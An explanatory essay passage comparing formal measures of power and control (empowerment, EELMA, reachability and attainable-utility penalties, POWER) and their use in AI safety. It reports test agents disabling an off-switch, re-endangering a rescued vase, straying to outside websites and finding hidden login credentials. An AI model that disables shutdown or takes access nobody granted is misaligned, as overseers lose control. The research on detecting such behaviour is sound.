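Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment by what the agent senses, which can differ from what it affects. In their companion paper, a simulated agent moves around an endless grid, one square at a time. It can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. When they add a box that the agent can both push and see, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can reach about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but can't see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that is visible but fixed in place slightly lowers empowerment nearby because it gets in the agent's way.

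Counting only the effects an agent can sense is sensible when the agent uses empowerment to decide what to do, since it can't learn to use an influence it never detects. It is less sensible for judging how much power an agent has over others. A prisoner might write letters that bring down a government abroad and die without hearing about it. To count this kind of influence, an analyst can measure how actions affect the state of the world rather than what the agent senses. This seems the better choice for judging an AI system's influence on people.

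### Which options can the agent carry out?

Most calculations of empowerment are "open-loop", meaning the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. With a policy, the agent can do more because it can respond to what it sees along the way. Salge and colleagues cite an example in which such feedback increases empowerment, but expect it to make little difference in most settings. Feedback makes no difference on the island because the agent there always knows which state it is in, but it can matter a great deal when an agent is unsure of its state.

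Suppose an agent wakes up in one of two rooms, with equal probability, and can't tell which. Each room has a left door and a right door, and the agent must take one. In one room, the left door leads outside and the right door leads to a locked cellar. In the other, the doors are the other way round.

Suppose an agent is in a room with two doors, one leading outside and the other to the cellar. An analyst who knows which door is which would calculate that the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If the agent doesn't know, each door is equally likely, from its point of view, to lead to either place. Its choice then makes no difference to the odds, so its empowerment is 0. Salge and colleagues state the general rule that empowerment calculated without any information about the current state can't exceed the average empowerment of an agent that always knows which state it is in.

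Now suppose the agent has a lamp that it can switch on before choosing a door. A fixed sequence of actions still doesn't help, because "switch on the lamp, then go left" leads outside only half the time. But the policy "switch on the lamp, then take the door that leads outside" always works, and so does the equivalent policy for the cellar. Letting the agent react to what it sees raises its two-step empowerment from 0 to 1 bit.

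Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves a general version of this. The paper is about "bridge interfaces", the sensors, tools and permissions through which an agent observes and affects the world. Csaky assumes that the agent can get from any state to any target by some sequence of actions. The agent still can't guarantee reaching a target if two states look the same to it and no single sequence works from both, because it has to act the same way in both and will fail in at least one. To guarantee success, it must either learn enough to tell the states apart or have what Csaky calls "strong overwrite authority", which means that a single sequence produces the target from any starting state. The paper is a working draft, but this proof takes only a few lines.

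For an analyst who knows the four-digit code, the prisoner with the keypad on the inside of his door can choose between an open door and a shut one, so he has 1 bit of empowerment. For the prisoner, any code he enters has one chance in 10,000 of working, so his empowerment over one attempt is practically 0. But if the lock allows unlimited attempts, he can open the door by trying all 10,000 codes in order, so he has overwrite authority over the door without knowing the code in advance. He would not have this authority if the lock jammed after three wrong attempts.

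Even the version for an agent with limited information assumes that the agent can find and follow the best policy. This is a big assumption for humanity. The formula has a single chooser, so a plan that requires eight billion people to coordinate counts as an option just like a plan that one person could carry out. An empowerment score for humanity that ignores this difference could be very high even if nobody could carry out any of the plans it counts.

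### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

An AI agent built on a language model acts by writing text, such as a command to a web browser, and mostly observes text too. Counting states doesn't work here because many different sentences can describe the same situation. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) present EELMA, a method that avoids this problem, which they first released in 2025.

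EELMA estimates a quantity called effective empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. The definition takes no maximum, so effective empowerment measures the influence the agent exerts under its actual policy, not the most it could exert.

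An agent that always did the same thing in the same situation would have an effective empowerment of 0, however skilful it was, because anyone who knew the situation would already know the action. In the hub, an agent that always walked to the garden would score 0, although its one-step empowerment is 1.58 bits. Song and colleagues prompt their agents with many different goals, which produces varied behaviour. Their estimator uses only observations and actions, but the result may still depend on which goals are in the prompts.

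To compute the estimate, EELMA first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so that paraphrases get similar numbers. Song and colleagues then train neural networks to pick out the observation that actually came later from a batch that includes observations from other runs. The networks do this once using the current observation and action, and once using the current observation alone. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to recognise, the action had a large influence. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

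The first tests of EELMA used text versions of a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the correct empowerment values could also be calculated directly. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. When the grid world's descriptions were reworded, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut the agents' effective empowerment in the grid world from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and their performance also fell.

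They then ran agents based on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B in WebArena, a set of simulated websites with tasks to complete. In three of its four domains, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with success, which counted for more the sooner it came. In the fourth, an online shop, the two had no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the shop's tasks depended on reasoning about prices, which more control over the website wouldn't improve. Across all four domains together, the correlation was only 0.39. Measures of variety, such as the number of different states visited, had even weaker correlations with success, from −0.04 to 0.16.

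In the simulated version of Reddit, 40% of the Qwen agent's runs went to outside websites, including the real Reddit, which raised its empowerment estimate even as it failed its tasks. In a test of customer service for a retailer, where the three models passed only 3% to 7% of the tasks, the weaker models had higher empowerment estimates because they made up many different invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. Their actions determined what they saw next, but only by changing the wording of the error.

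I would trust the measure more as a detector than as a general test of ability. The web comparison covered only four language models, all now far less capable than the best current models, so its correlations are weak evidence about today's systems.

The most promising use of empowerment estimates may be to help people notice when an AI system gains access that nobody meant it to have. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from one of the websites, so agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page. When an agent typed valid credentials, its estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits, against −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure shows how rough the estimates are. A rise in an AI system's empowerment isn't necessarily good for the people around it, so some researchers want to train AI systems to raise a human's empowerment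 instead.

### Which differences matter?

The most serious objection to using empowerment to measure steering is that it treats every distinguishable outcome as equally important. Suppose someone installs ten lamps in the cell, and the agent can set all of them with one action. The agent is still confined for life, but it can now choose among 1,024 patterns, so its one-step empowerment is 10 bits, far more than an agent in the garden has at any horizon.

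In Csaky's test of this, an agent has to discover a hidden 4-bit number but can also set an 8-bit display that has nothing to do with the task. An agent that maximises empowerment spends its time on the display and then guesses the number, getting it right 6.2% of the time, or one time in sixteen. Csaky built the test to produce this failure, so it shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. The retail agents with their error messages suggest that it also happens outside invented examples.

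Klyubin and colleagues saw part of the problem from the start. They ask whether turning a page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. It is different if the feeling of the hand moving counts, but not if only the visible page counts. Their formula allows either answer because the analyst can replace the final sensor reading with any function of what happens after the actions begin. If only the agent's location counts, the lamps in the cell do not increase its empowerment.

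The same approach helps with the raft if the analyst treats the raft, the wrecks and death as one outcome, "doomed". The raft's one-step empowerment then falls from 1.58 bits to 0, because all three of its actions have the same result. The hub and the garden tie at 2 bits because both have four outcomes over two steps, and different ways of dying no longer add to the garden's empowerment. But to group the states this way, the analyst must first compute the viability kernel to find out which ones are doomed. The analyst must also decide that the differences between doomed states don't matter, though they might matter to an agent on the raft that wants to leave a message on a particular reef.

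Another reply is to bring in goals directly. Csaky proposes a "relevance gate", which counts control over something only if changing it would affect the agent's expected reward or help it learn what it needs for its task. An agent with this gate ignores the display and finds the hidden number every time. But the analyst has to specify a task, and empowerment was attractive because it didn't require one. The gate also only includes or excludes each kind of control, without grading it. Song and colleagues point out that one strong job offer can help more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. To represent that, a measure has to account for how good the options are as well as whether they are relevant.

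A defender of empowerment can answer that it leaves out goals on purpose. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because they might want to open one some day. Jung and colleagues give this some support with a simulated taxi. Its empowerment rises near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger is aboard, near the destination, although nobody gave the program the goal of carrying passengers. Empowerment can therefore identify useful states when useful actions also open up new possibilities. Salge and colleagues accept that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out useful actions that don't open up new possibilities.

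This defence works best for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want. But an agent usually knows something about its future goals. It may not know whether it will want to be in the hut or the garden next year, but be fairly sure that it won't want to be on a reef. POWER is one way to use that knowledge without committing to a single task. It is based on how well the agent could do on average over a range of possible goals.

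## Preserving options: counting them, keeping them reachable, weighing them by goals

Economists studied the value of keeping options open long before AI researchers defined POWER. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) modelled a person who picks a set of options now and one option from that set later. For example, a traveller might book a hotel tonight and decide in the morning whether to visit the beach or a museum.

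On the simplest view, a set of options is worth exactly as much as the best option in it. If the traveller prefers the beach, a hotel near both the beach and the museum is then no better than one near the beach alone. But she may reasonably prefer the hotel near both, because it might rain. Kreps allows for this. He assumes that a set is at least as good as any part of it, and that two sets together can be strictly better than either one. He also needs a consistency condition: if some options add nothing to a set, they add nothing to a larger set that contains it. He then proves that the person ranks sets as if she were using the formula

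V(A) = Σ max u(x, s),

where the sum covers her possible future moods s, the maximum covers the options x in the set A, and u(x, s) is how much she would value x in mood s. In other words, she finds the best option for each mood and adds up the values.

Suppose the traveller has two possible moods. In one she values the beach at 1 and everything else at 0, and in the other she values the museum at 1 and everything else at 0. The beach or the museum alone scores 1, and the two together score 2. If the hotel is also near a car park that she would never want to visit, the score stays at 2. An extra option raises the score only if it would be the best one available in at least one mood.

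The analyst can infer the list of moods from the person's choices between sets, though in Kreps's original setting different lists can explain the same choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) enriches the sets people choose between and shows that the list of possible future preferences is then essentially unique. The model also lets a person prefer fewer options in some circumstances, as a sleepwalker on the island might prefer to have the beach fenced off.

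Kreps's formula measures how much the person expects to benefit from having options, not how much control she has. A prisoner who is certain he will never want to leave his cell gets no value from an unlocked door. He would still have more control over his future with the door unlocked, even if he never used it.

### Counting options

Suppose someone prefers the garden to the cell, and consider three sets: the garden alone, the cell alone, and a choice between them. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001), a survey of this field, explains that the right ranking depends on its purpose. If only the final outcome matters, the garden alone is as good as the choice. If she also values her freedom, or thinks she might change her mind, the choice is best and the cell alone is worst. If the ranking is meant to reflect only freedom, the choice comes first and the garden alone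 ties with the cell alone, even though she prefers the garden.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, worked out where that last idea leads. They proposed three axioms:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with one option each give the same amount of freedom.
- Strict monotonicity: a choice between two different options gives more freedom than either option alone.
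- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Each axiom seems plausible, but the only consistent ranking that satisfies all three counts the options. The island illustrates the proof. Under the first axiom, the garden alone gives as much freedom as the cell alone, and the hub alone gives as much as death alone. Under independence, adding the same new option to both sides keeps them equal. Adding the hub to the first pair shows that a choice between the hub and the garden gives as much freedom as a choice between the hub and the cell. Adding the cell to the second pair shows that a choice between the hub and the cell gives as much freedom as a choice between death and the cell. A person who can choose between the hub and the garden is therefore exactly as free as one who can choose between life imprisonment and death.

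Swapping options one at a time, as before, shows that any two sets of equal size rank equally. Strict monotonicity and independence then imply that every set is better than any set with one option fewer, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

The first axiom is enough to rank the cell and death as equal in freedom. An agent in the cell has one option, to stay there, and a dead agent also has only one. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees states the axiom as a rule that two one-option sets "always" yield an equal amount of freedom.

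The economist Amartya Sen objected that the value of the options matters as well as their number. Three dreadful options give someone less freedom than three good ones. Anyone who agrees with Sen has to reject the first axiom or independence, because those two alone produce the tie between the hub-or-garden choice and the cell-or-death choice. Pattanaik and Xu may not mind this, since they themselves call counting a "naive" principle. Their theorem is probably most useful for showing that a set of harmless-looking assumptions can't all be right.

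Independence also looks doubtful because it ignores how similar the options are. Suppose one traveller can only take a train and another can only take a red bus, and a blue bus becomes available to both. The first can now choose between a train and a bus, while the second can choose only between buses of different colours. Independence implies that they are still equally free, which seems wrong. The lamps in the cell raised the same difficulty for empowerment. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, responds with a criterion that compares the range of the options in each set, and then considers how to settle conflicts between the range of options and their number.

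Another response is to combine the number of options with their value, an approach Foster covers in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, a survey of these rankings. One simple rule compares the best option in each set and uses the number of options only to break ties. This handles Sen's dreadful options well, but it nearly ignores freedom. If the garden is even slightly better than anywhere else, the rule ranks a person who must stay there forever above one who can choose freely among a hundred other places.

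These rankings also assume that the agent does the choosing. An analyst who listed both lottery rooms as options would give the lottery a score of two, even though a coin toss determines the room. Barberà and colleagues treat separately the sets where chance determines the outcome.

### Keeping states reachable

AI safety researchers faced a similar problem. A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way because nobody specified that vases matter. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty that would discourage the agent, here an AI system, from closing off possibilities.

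Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(x; b).

Here x is the state after the agent's action, b is the baseline state it is compared with, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, so an agent asked to make an omelette may still break eggs.

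The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum is over all policies. With γ equal to 1, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to y. Relative reachability is then

d(x; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0),

where the sum covers all |S| states. To calculate it, go through every state, write down how much harder it has become to reach compared with the baseline, write 0 if it has become easier, and take the average.

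Earlier penalties depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline. That makes breaking a hundred vases no worse than breaking one, since the agent can't undo either. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. If the agent pushes the box down, the box gets stuck in a corner. If the agent pushes it right, it can still be moved back, but the agent ends up on the other side of it, so neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state. Agents with the older penalty took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner. Agents with relative reachability took the longer route, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

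Relative reachability also differs from any measure that only counts the remaining options. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that replaces a dish of sushi with a vase. Its empowerment might stay the same, because it loses some possible outcomes and gains others. Relative reachability would still penalise the agent for the lost sushi, because gaining other outcomes doesn't cancel that loss.

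### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline turned out to matter as much as the formula. Each candidate gives the agent a reason to do something strange:

- The starting state: the agent pays for any lasting change since it began, even if somebody else caused it. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry human, and the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the human from eating it.
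- Inaction from the start: the agent compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never done anything. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, because it would have broken without the agent.
- Inaction for one step: the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This avoids both problems, since the agent pays once for each action and then moves on.

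Relative reachability with the one-step baseline performed close to the best possible in the sushi, vase and box worlds. Each is a tiny world built to expose one known problem, and Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding these behaviours "a bare minimum" for a safe and useful agent. They also point out a remaining weakness. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent is not penalised for spilling the coffee while driving.

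### Reachability on the island

In the original method, R describes what the AI system can reach. To apply the same formula to a person on the island, we can let R describe what the person can reach, use staying put as the baseline, and set γ to 1.

A person in the hub can reach seven states: the hub, the garden, the cell, the raft, the two wrecks and death. If a robot moves her to the cell, she can reach only the cell. She loses access to six of the island's ten states, so the penalty is 0.6.

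If the robot kills her instead, she can reach only death. She has again lost six states, so the penalty is again 0.6. This is the same tie that followed from Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom, but here it arises because losing access to the cell counts as much as losing access to death.

The formula also penalizes the fence around the beach more than pushing the person out to sea on the raft. The fence gets a penalty of 0.4 because it stops her from reaching the raft, both wrecks and death. Pushing her out to sea gets only 0.3 because she loses just the hub, the garden and the cell. A robot minimizing its penalty would therefore set her adrift rather than build the fence.

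As a remedy, Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it. The right-hand column below shows the penalties if the raft, the wrecks and death have a weight of 0 and the other six states keep a weight of 1.

| Event | All states equal | Raft, wrecks and death at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot moves the person from the hub to the cell | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Robot kills the person in the hub | 0.6 | 0.3 |
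| Robot fences off the beach | 0.4 | 0 |
| Robot pushes the person from the garden out to sea | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With these weights, killing her is worse than imprisoning her, the fence carries no penalty, and setting her adrift is as bad as killing her immediately. These results seem right, but they depend on the weights, which came from a judgement that people don't need access to reefs and death. Krakovna and colleagues hope that AI systems could learn such weights from human feedback.

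### Keeping goals attainable

Soon afterwards, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measured options by goals instead of states. Its method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action if it changes how well the AI system could pursue a range of other goals.

One argument for preserving options starts from the problem that designers often give an AI system the wrong goal and correct it later. The correction is useless if the system has already destroyed what it would need for the right goal. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine can't make the parts its designers wanted, even if they fix its instructions the next day. Nobody knows in advance what the right goal will be, but a broken machine gets in the way of many goals, so the right one is probably among them.

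The designer therefore supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each of which stands for a possible goal. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could collect of auxiliary reward i, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s and pursued that reward from then on. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where the sum covers the auxiliary rewards. The agent then maximises

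R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the main reward, λ sets the level of caution, and Scale(s) is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose an agent is in the hub, the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that ends in the garden, and the discount factor is 0.9.

1. If the agent stays put for one step, it gets nothing now. It can go to the garden on the next step and stay there forever, which is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.
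2. If it goes to the garden at once, it gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.
3. If it drops into the cell, it gets 0.

Going to the garden therefore has a penalty of |10 − 9| = 1, and going to the cell has a penalty of |0 − 9| = 9. Dividing both penalties by the scale, 9, gives about 0.11 and 1.

Turner and colleagues deliberately penalize gains in ability as well as losses, so the agent is penalized for going to the garden because going there makes it better able to get what the auxiliary reward describes. Suppose an agent is about to be switched off and can prevent this by disabling the switch. An agent that is switched off can't pursue anything, so disabling the switch greatly increases its ability to pursue almost every goal. The agent therefore gets a large penalty for disabling the switch, whereas it would get none if only losses counted.

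The disadvantage is that the method can penalise a rescue as heavily as an injury. Suppose the trapdoor opened for a single step, and an agent in the cell climbed out to the hub. Its attainable value would rise from 0 to 9, so its penalty before scaling would be 9, the same as for jumping in. Krakovna and colleagues likewise warn that penalising every difference can stop an agent from making desirable changes.

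### What the tests found

Turner and colleagues tried the method in five grid worlds. In each one, the agent could do its task but might also cause harm or behave perversely, by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a human, disabling an off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger, or interfering with a pallet on its way to a human. They drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, so the penalty contained no information about crates, humans or vases.

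An ordinary learning agent failed in three of the five worlds, while the full version of attainable utility preservation succeeded in all five. When Turner and colleagues changed the method to penalise only losses, the agent disabled the off-switch. When they compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, the agent put the vase back. The full version needed an accurate model of the world to look nine steps ahead. A simpler version that learned without such a model also disabled the off-switch, because the difference it could detect one step ahead was small.

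Most surprisingly, only five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects in the crate world. If different goals depended on unrelated things, it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one that discouraged this particular harm. Turner and colleagues conclude that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. This is plausible for their grid worlds, where a crate in the corner affects a large share of the possible states. But in a large and complicated world, a random goal might depend mainly on things that nobody cares about.

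The penalty can also make the agent too cautious. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to 0 and produced a scaled penalty of 1. With λ above 1, the penalty exceeded the reward for finishing, so the agent never finished its task.

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but this isn't good evidence that goals work better than states. Turner and colleagues attribute the failures to its baseline and to not counting gains, and they expect it would pass all five tests with their baseline and their treatment of gains. Relative reachability is also a special case of their method, in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state.

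*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a version of the same work and places it within the larger problem of AI systems that seek power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting λ while the system is running, so designers no longer have to fix it in advance. The adjustment uses a statistical technique that guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The paper also replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions, so a designer doesn't have to work out optimal behaviour for every auxiliary goal. The guarantee can cover only outcomes that someone has identified as undesirable, so it doesn't settle which losses of ability should count.

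### The AI's options and the human's

Attainable utility preservation protects what the AI system could attain. Its defenders can say that this helps people indirectly, because the designers can still get many things done as long as the system can pursue many goals and they can change its goal. But the people affected by the system's actions may be no better off.

Suppose a robot lives on the island with a person and can move her between the hub, the garden and the cell in a single step. She can't leave the cell by herself, and she has no say in where the robot moves her. The auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that ends with her in the garden. Whether the robot leaves her in the hub for now or locks her in the cell, it can move her to the garden on the next step, so the attainable value is 9 in both cases and the penalty for locking her up is 0.

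The auxiliary goal in this example is entirely about the person, so adding more goals about her wouldn't help. The robot has kept all its options, including the option to release her, while she has lost all of hers. To protect her, the formula would have to measure what she could achieve through her own choices.

### POWER

A second 2019 paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), measures power by an agent's ability to achieve goals. It starts from the informal idea that someone under physical restraint has little power, because restraint makes most goals harder to pursue. The paper is best known for proving the tendency in its title, but the measure can be used separately and doesn't depend on what the agent is.

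To calculate POWER at a state s:

1. Draw a goal at random. A goal here is a reward function R, which gives a number to every state.
2. Work out V(s), the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards, with each later step discounted by a factor γ.
3. Subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, since the agent has no control over where it starts.
4. Multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, which turns the total into an average per step.
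5. Repeat for all possible goals and take the average.

In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over goals.

An agent with γ close to 1 is far-sighted, because it values distant rewards almost as much as the next one. In the limit as γ approaches 1, only the reward of the state where the agent settles forever matters. Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. If the agent can settle in only one state, its reward there is 1/2 on average. If it can choose between two, it picks the better one and gets 2/3 on average, and with n to choose from it gets n/(n + 1).

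From the hub, the agent can settle in the hub, the garden, the cell or death. It can't settle on the raft or in a wreck, because it passes through them in one step. These four destinations give the hub a POWER of 4/5, and the garden has the same four, so its POWER is also 4/5. An agent on the ledge can settle on the ledge, in the cell or in death, which gives 3/4. In the lottery, the agent spends half its time in each room whatever it does, so it gets the average of the two rewards, not the better of them, which gives 1/2.

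| State | All goals | Death scores 0 under every goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hub and garden | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| Ledge | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Cell | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lottery A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Raft and both wrecks | 1/2 | 0 |
| Death | 1/2 | 0 |

The middle column ranks the states sensibly. The hub and the garden come first, the ledge is slightly behind, and states without a lasting choice come last. As with empowerment, a short horizon would spoil this ranking. An extremely short-sighted agent cares only about its next state, and on the raft it has three to choose from, so the raft's POWER is 3/4, the same as the hub's. At a discount factor of 0.9, the raft's POWER has already dropped to 0.525.

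POWER has the same form as Kreps's formula. Both find the agent's best option for each goal it might have, then combine the results. Kreps infers the possible goals from a person's choices, whereas Turner and colleagues have the analyst supply them.

### How much depends on the choice of goals

An analyst can get almost any answer by choosing the goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if every goal is to be in a state the agent can never leave, such as being switched off, that state has the most POWER.

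Turner and colleagues answer this by comparing the states' POWER as rewards are reassigned among them. The ten simplest goals on the island each give a reward of 1 for one state and 0 for the rest. A far-sighted agent in the hub can fully achieve four of them, while an agent in the cell can achieve only the goal of being in the cell. The hub therefore has more POWER than the cell under three goals (those for the hub, the garden and death), and the two tie under the other seven. Compared with the ledge, the hub has more POWER under two goals and less under one. Turner and colleagues prove a general version: if one state's options include a copy of another's, then among all the ways of reassigning rewards to states, the first state has more POWER at least as often as the second.

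This is a fair reply if all reassignments are equally relevant, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) reports a similar objection by Gallow, who argues that conclusions about what agents with random desires will do depend on which distribution of desires one assumes.

Suppose the ten lamps in the cell are part of the state and each of their 1,024 patterns has its own random reward. The agent can then settle on its favourite pattern, so the cell's POWER rises from 1/2 to 1,024/1,025, far above the hub's. If rewards depend only on the agent's location, every pattern in the cell is worth the same, and the cell's POWER stays at 1/2. So POWER can deal with trivial options only after someone has decided that they are trivial.

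### Why imprisonment ties with death

The cell and death have the same POWER because the agent can't leave either state and both have the same average value across the list of goals. For every goal that assigns 0.9 to the cell and 0.2 to death, an equally likely goal swaps the two values.

Any way of averaging over goals will rate the cell and death equally if it gives equal weight to goals that differ only in how the states are labeled. If we swap the names "cell" and "death" in the table of transitions, each still leads only to itself, so a measure that uses only those transitions and an even-handed list of goals cannot distinguish them. This result matches Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom, which Turner and colleagues never assumed.

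The obvious repair is to leave out goals that death would satisfy. The right-hand column of the table shows the result if death scores 0 under every goal and the other rewards stay the same. The cell stays at 1/2, while death, the raft and the wrecks fall to 0. The fence around the beach also no longer lowers the hub's POWER, which is 3/4 with or without it. When all goals were included, the fence lowered the hub's POWER from 4/5 to 3/4 by removing death as a destination.

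The restricted measure depends on a value judgement. Most people would accept that death is worse than anything else on the island, but a patient who wants the option of an assisted death loses something important if a hospital takes it away, and the restricted measure would not count that loss. The analyst could go further and give the cell a score of 0 as well, because hardly anyone wants to live in one. The cell would then tie with death again, as it did when we removed it from the permitted states in the viability kernel, because in both cases someone decided in advance that the cell was bad.

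The cell scores 1/2 in the right-hand column because an average goal is half satisfied there whatever the agent does. We can measure how much depends on the agent's choices by subtracting the worst it could do from the best it could do. With all goals included and a far-sighted agent, the difference is 3/5 in the hub and 1/2 on the ledge, but 0 in the cell, the lottery and death. Restricting the goals leaves the difference at 0 in both the cell and death. The repair therefore separates a live prisoner from a dead one by how well things turn out for them, although neither has any control.

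As with empowerment, that tie may be acceptable in a measure of steering. It becomes dangerous if an AI system uses the measure to decide how to treat people, because locking someone up and killing them would then count as equally bad.

POWER also has the same trouble with the ledge as empowerment. Once the beach is fenced off, the hub and the ledge tie, here at 3/4. Under POWER, the agent gets one goal at the start and keeps it, so whether it could pursue another goal afterwards makes no difference. If the agent instead settles in the best place for its first goal and then gets a new, unrelated one, the hub scores higher than the ledge. From the fenced-off hub, it has a two in three chance of ending up in the hub or the garden, where it still has three destinations, and its average POWER for the second goal is 2/3. From the ledge, it has a two in three chance of ending up in the cell or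 dead, and the average is 7/12.

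## Control as the ability to set and reach goals

POWER takes account of what an agent might want, but the analyst draws each goal at random and the agent never changes it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make choosing goals part of control. They say an agent is in control if it can "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and then reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that the agent wants.

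Each condition excludes something from humanity's control. Faster-than-light travel isn't plausibly attainable. Winning a lottery is possible but not reliable, and luck doesn't count as control. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, even though people want the sun to rise, because it will rise whatever they do.

On the island, an agent in the cell or the lottery has no control by this definition, because an agent in the cell stays there whatever it does and the next lottery room is random. The definition also separates the hub from the ledge, because only an agent in the hub can leave, change its mind and pursue a new goal. Empowerment and POWER both gave the two places equal scores once someone had fenced off the beach.

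Chin and colleagues' definition has no scale, and it leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context. They write control as a function f(g, s), which is "yes" if the means s can reliably achieve the goal g. An agent controls a particular goal if at least one of its means gives a "yes" for that goal. It is in control generally if every goal it sets gives a "yes" with the means it uses.

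Taken literally, this definition lets an agent gain control by wanting less. Suppose the life prisoner has stopped wanting anything except to pace his cell in the afternoon. He does so reliably, and it wouldn't happen without him, so he is in control. Chin and colleagues can answer that control exists at different levels, and that he controls his afternoons but not where he lives. This is a good answer, but it counts living elsewhere as a goal, and he no longer has that goal. A measure of control therefore has to cover goals the agent could have as well as those it does have, which POWER is meant to do.

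### What an agent needs to be in control

Chin and colleagues use "entity" for whoever sets a goal and "system" for whatever the entity uses to achieve it. If an office manager wants the building at 20°C, she is the entity. The thermostat and heater are her system, because she uses them to reach that temperature and they don't set goals of their own.

The entity that sets a goal can also be part of the system that reaches it. The United States government set the goal of landing a man on the moon and, along with up to 400,000 workers, was part of the system that did so. One entity can also work inside another's system. For example, a delivery company sets a driver's route, and the driver, who has his own goals, decides how to drive it. An AI system can be an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious.

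To be in control, an entity needs four things:

- The ability to set and reset goals: someone looking for a job must be able to choose which jobs to apply for, and to choose others when those applications fail.
- A working control loop: the system must sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, then sense the results and go round again.
- Requisite variety: the system must have enough different responses for the disturbances it meets. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard.
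- Sufficient alignment: the parts of the system must not work against the entity's goals. A driver who steals the parcels is in control of his own goals, but he takes control away from the company.

The idea of requisite variety comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Chin and colleagues add that what matters is the variety of responses a system will actually use. In 2014 the Swiss air force had planes but operated them only during business hours, so when an incident happened outside those hours, it had to call on France and Italy.

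Variety and alignment often conflict. If the company gives its drivers more freedom, they can deal with more road closures, but they can also do more things that the company doesn't want. Strict rules have the opposite effect. An entity that delegates therefore can't usually maximise both, and it may have to give up some direct control to achieve its larger goals.

### Three ways to stop setting goals

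An agent can lose control even if its means of achieving goals are intact. Chin and colleagues describe three ways in which goal-setting fails.

The agent may be unable to set any goals, like a patient in a coma. The patient still exists and may recover, so they have lost control but not persistence.

An agent that sets goals it cannot reach may lose some of its ability to reach others. An unemployed man who applies only for jobs far beyond his qualifications may eventually become destitute, and so less able to pursue even modest goals. This kind of failure is especially relevant to whether control will last because it makes further failure more likely.

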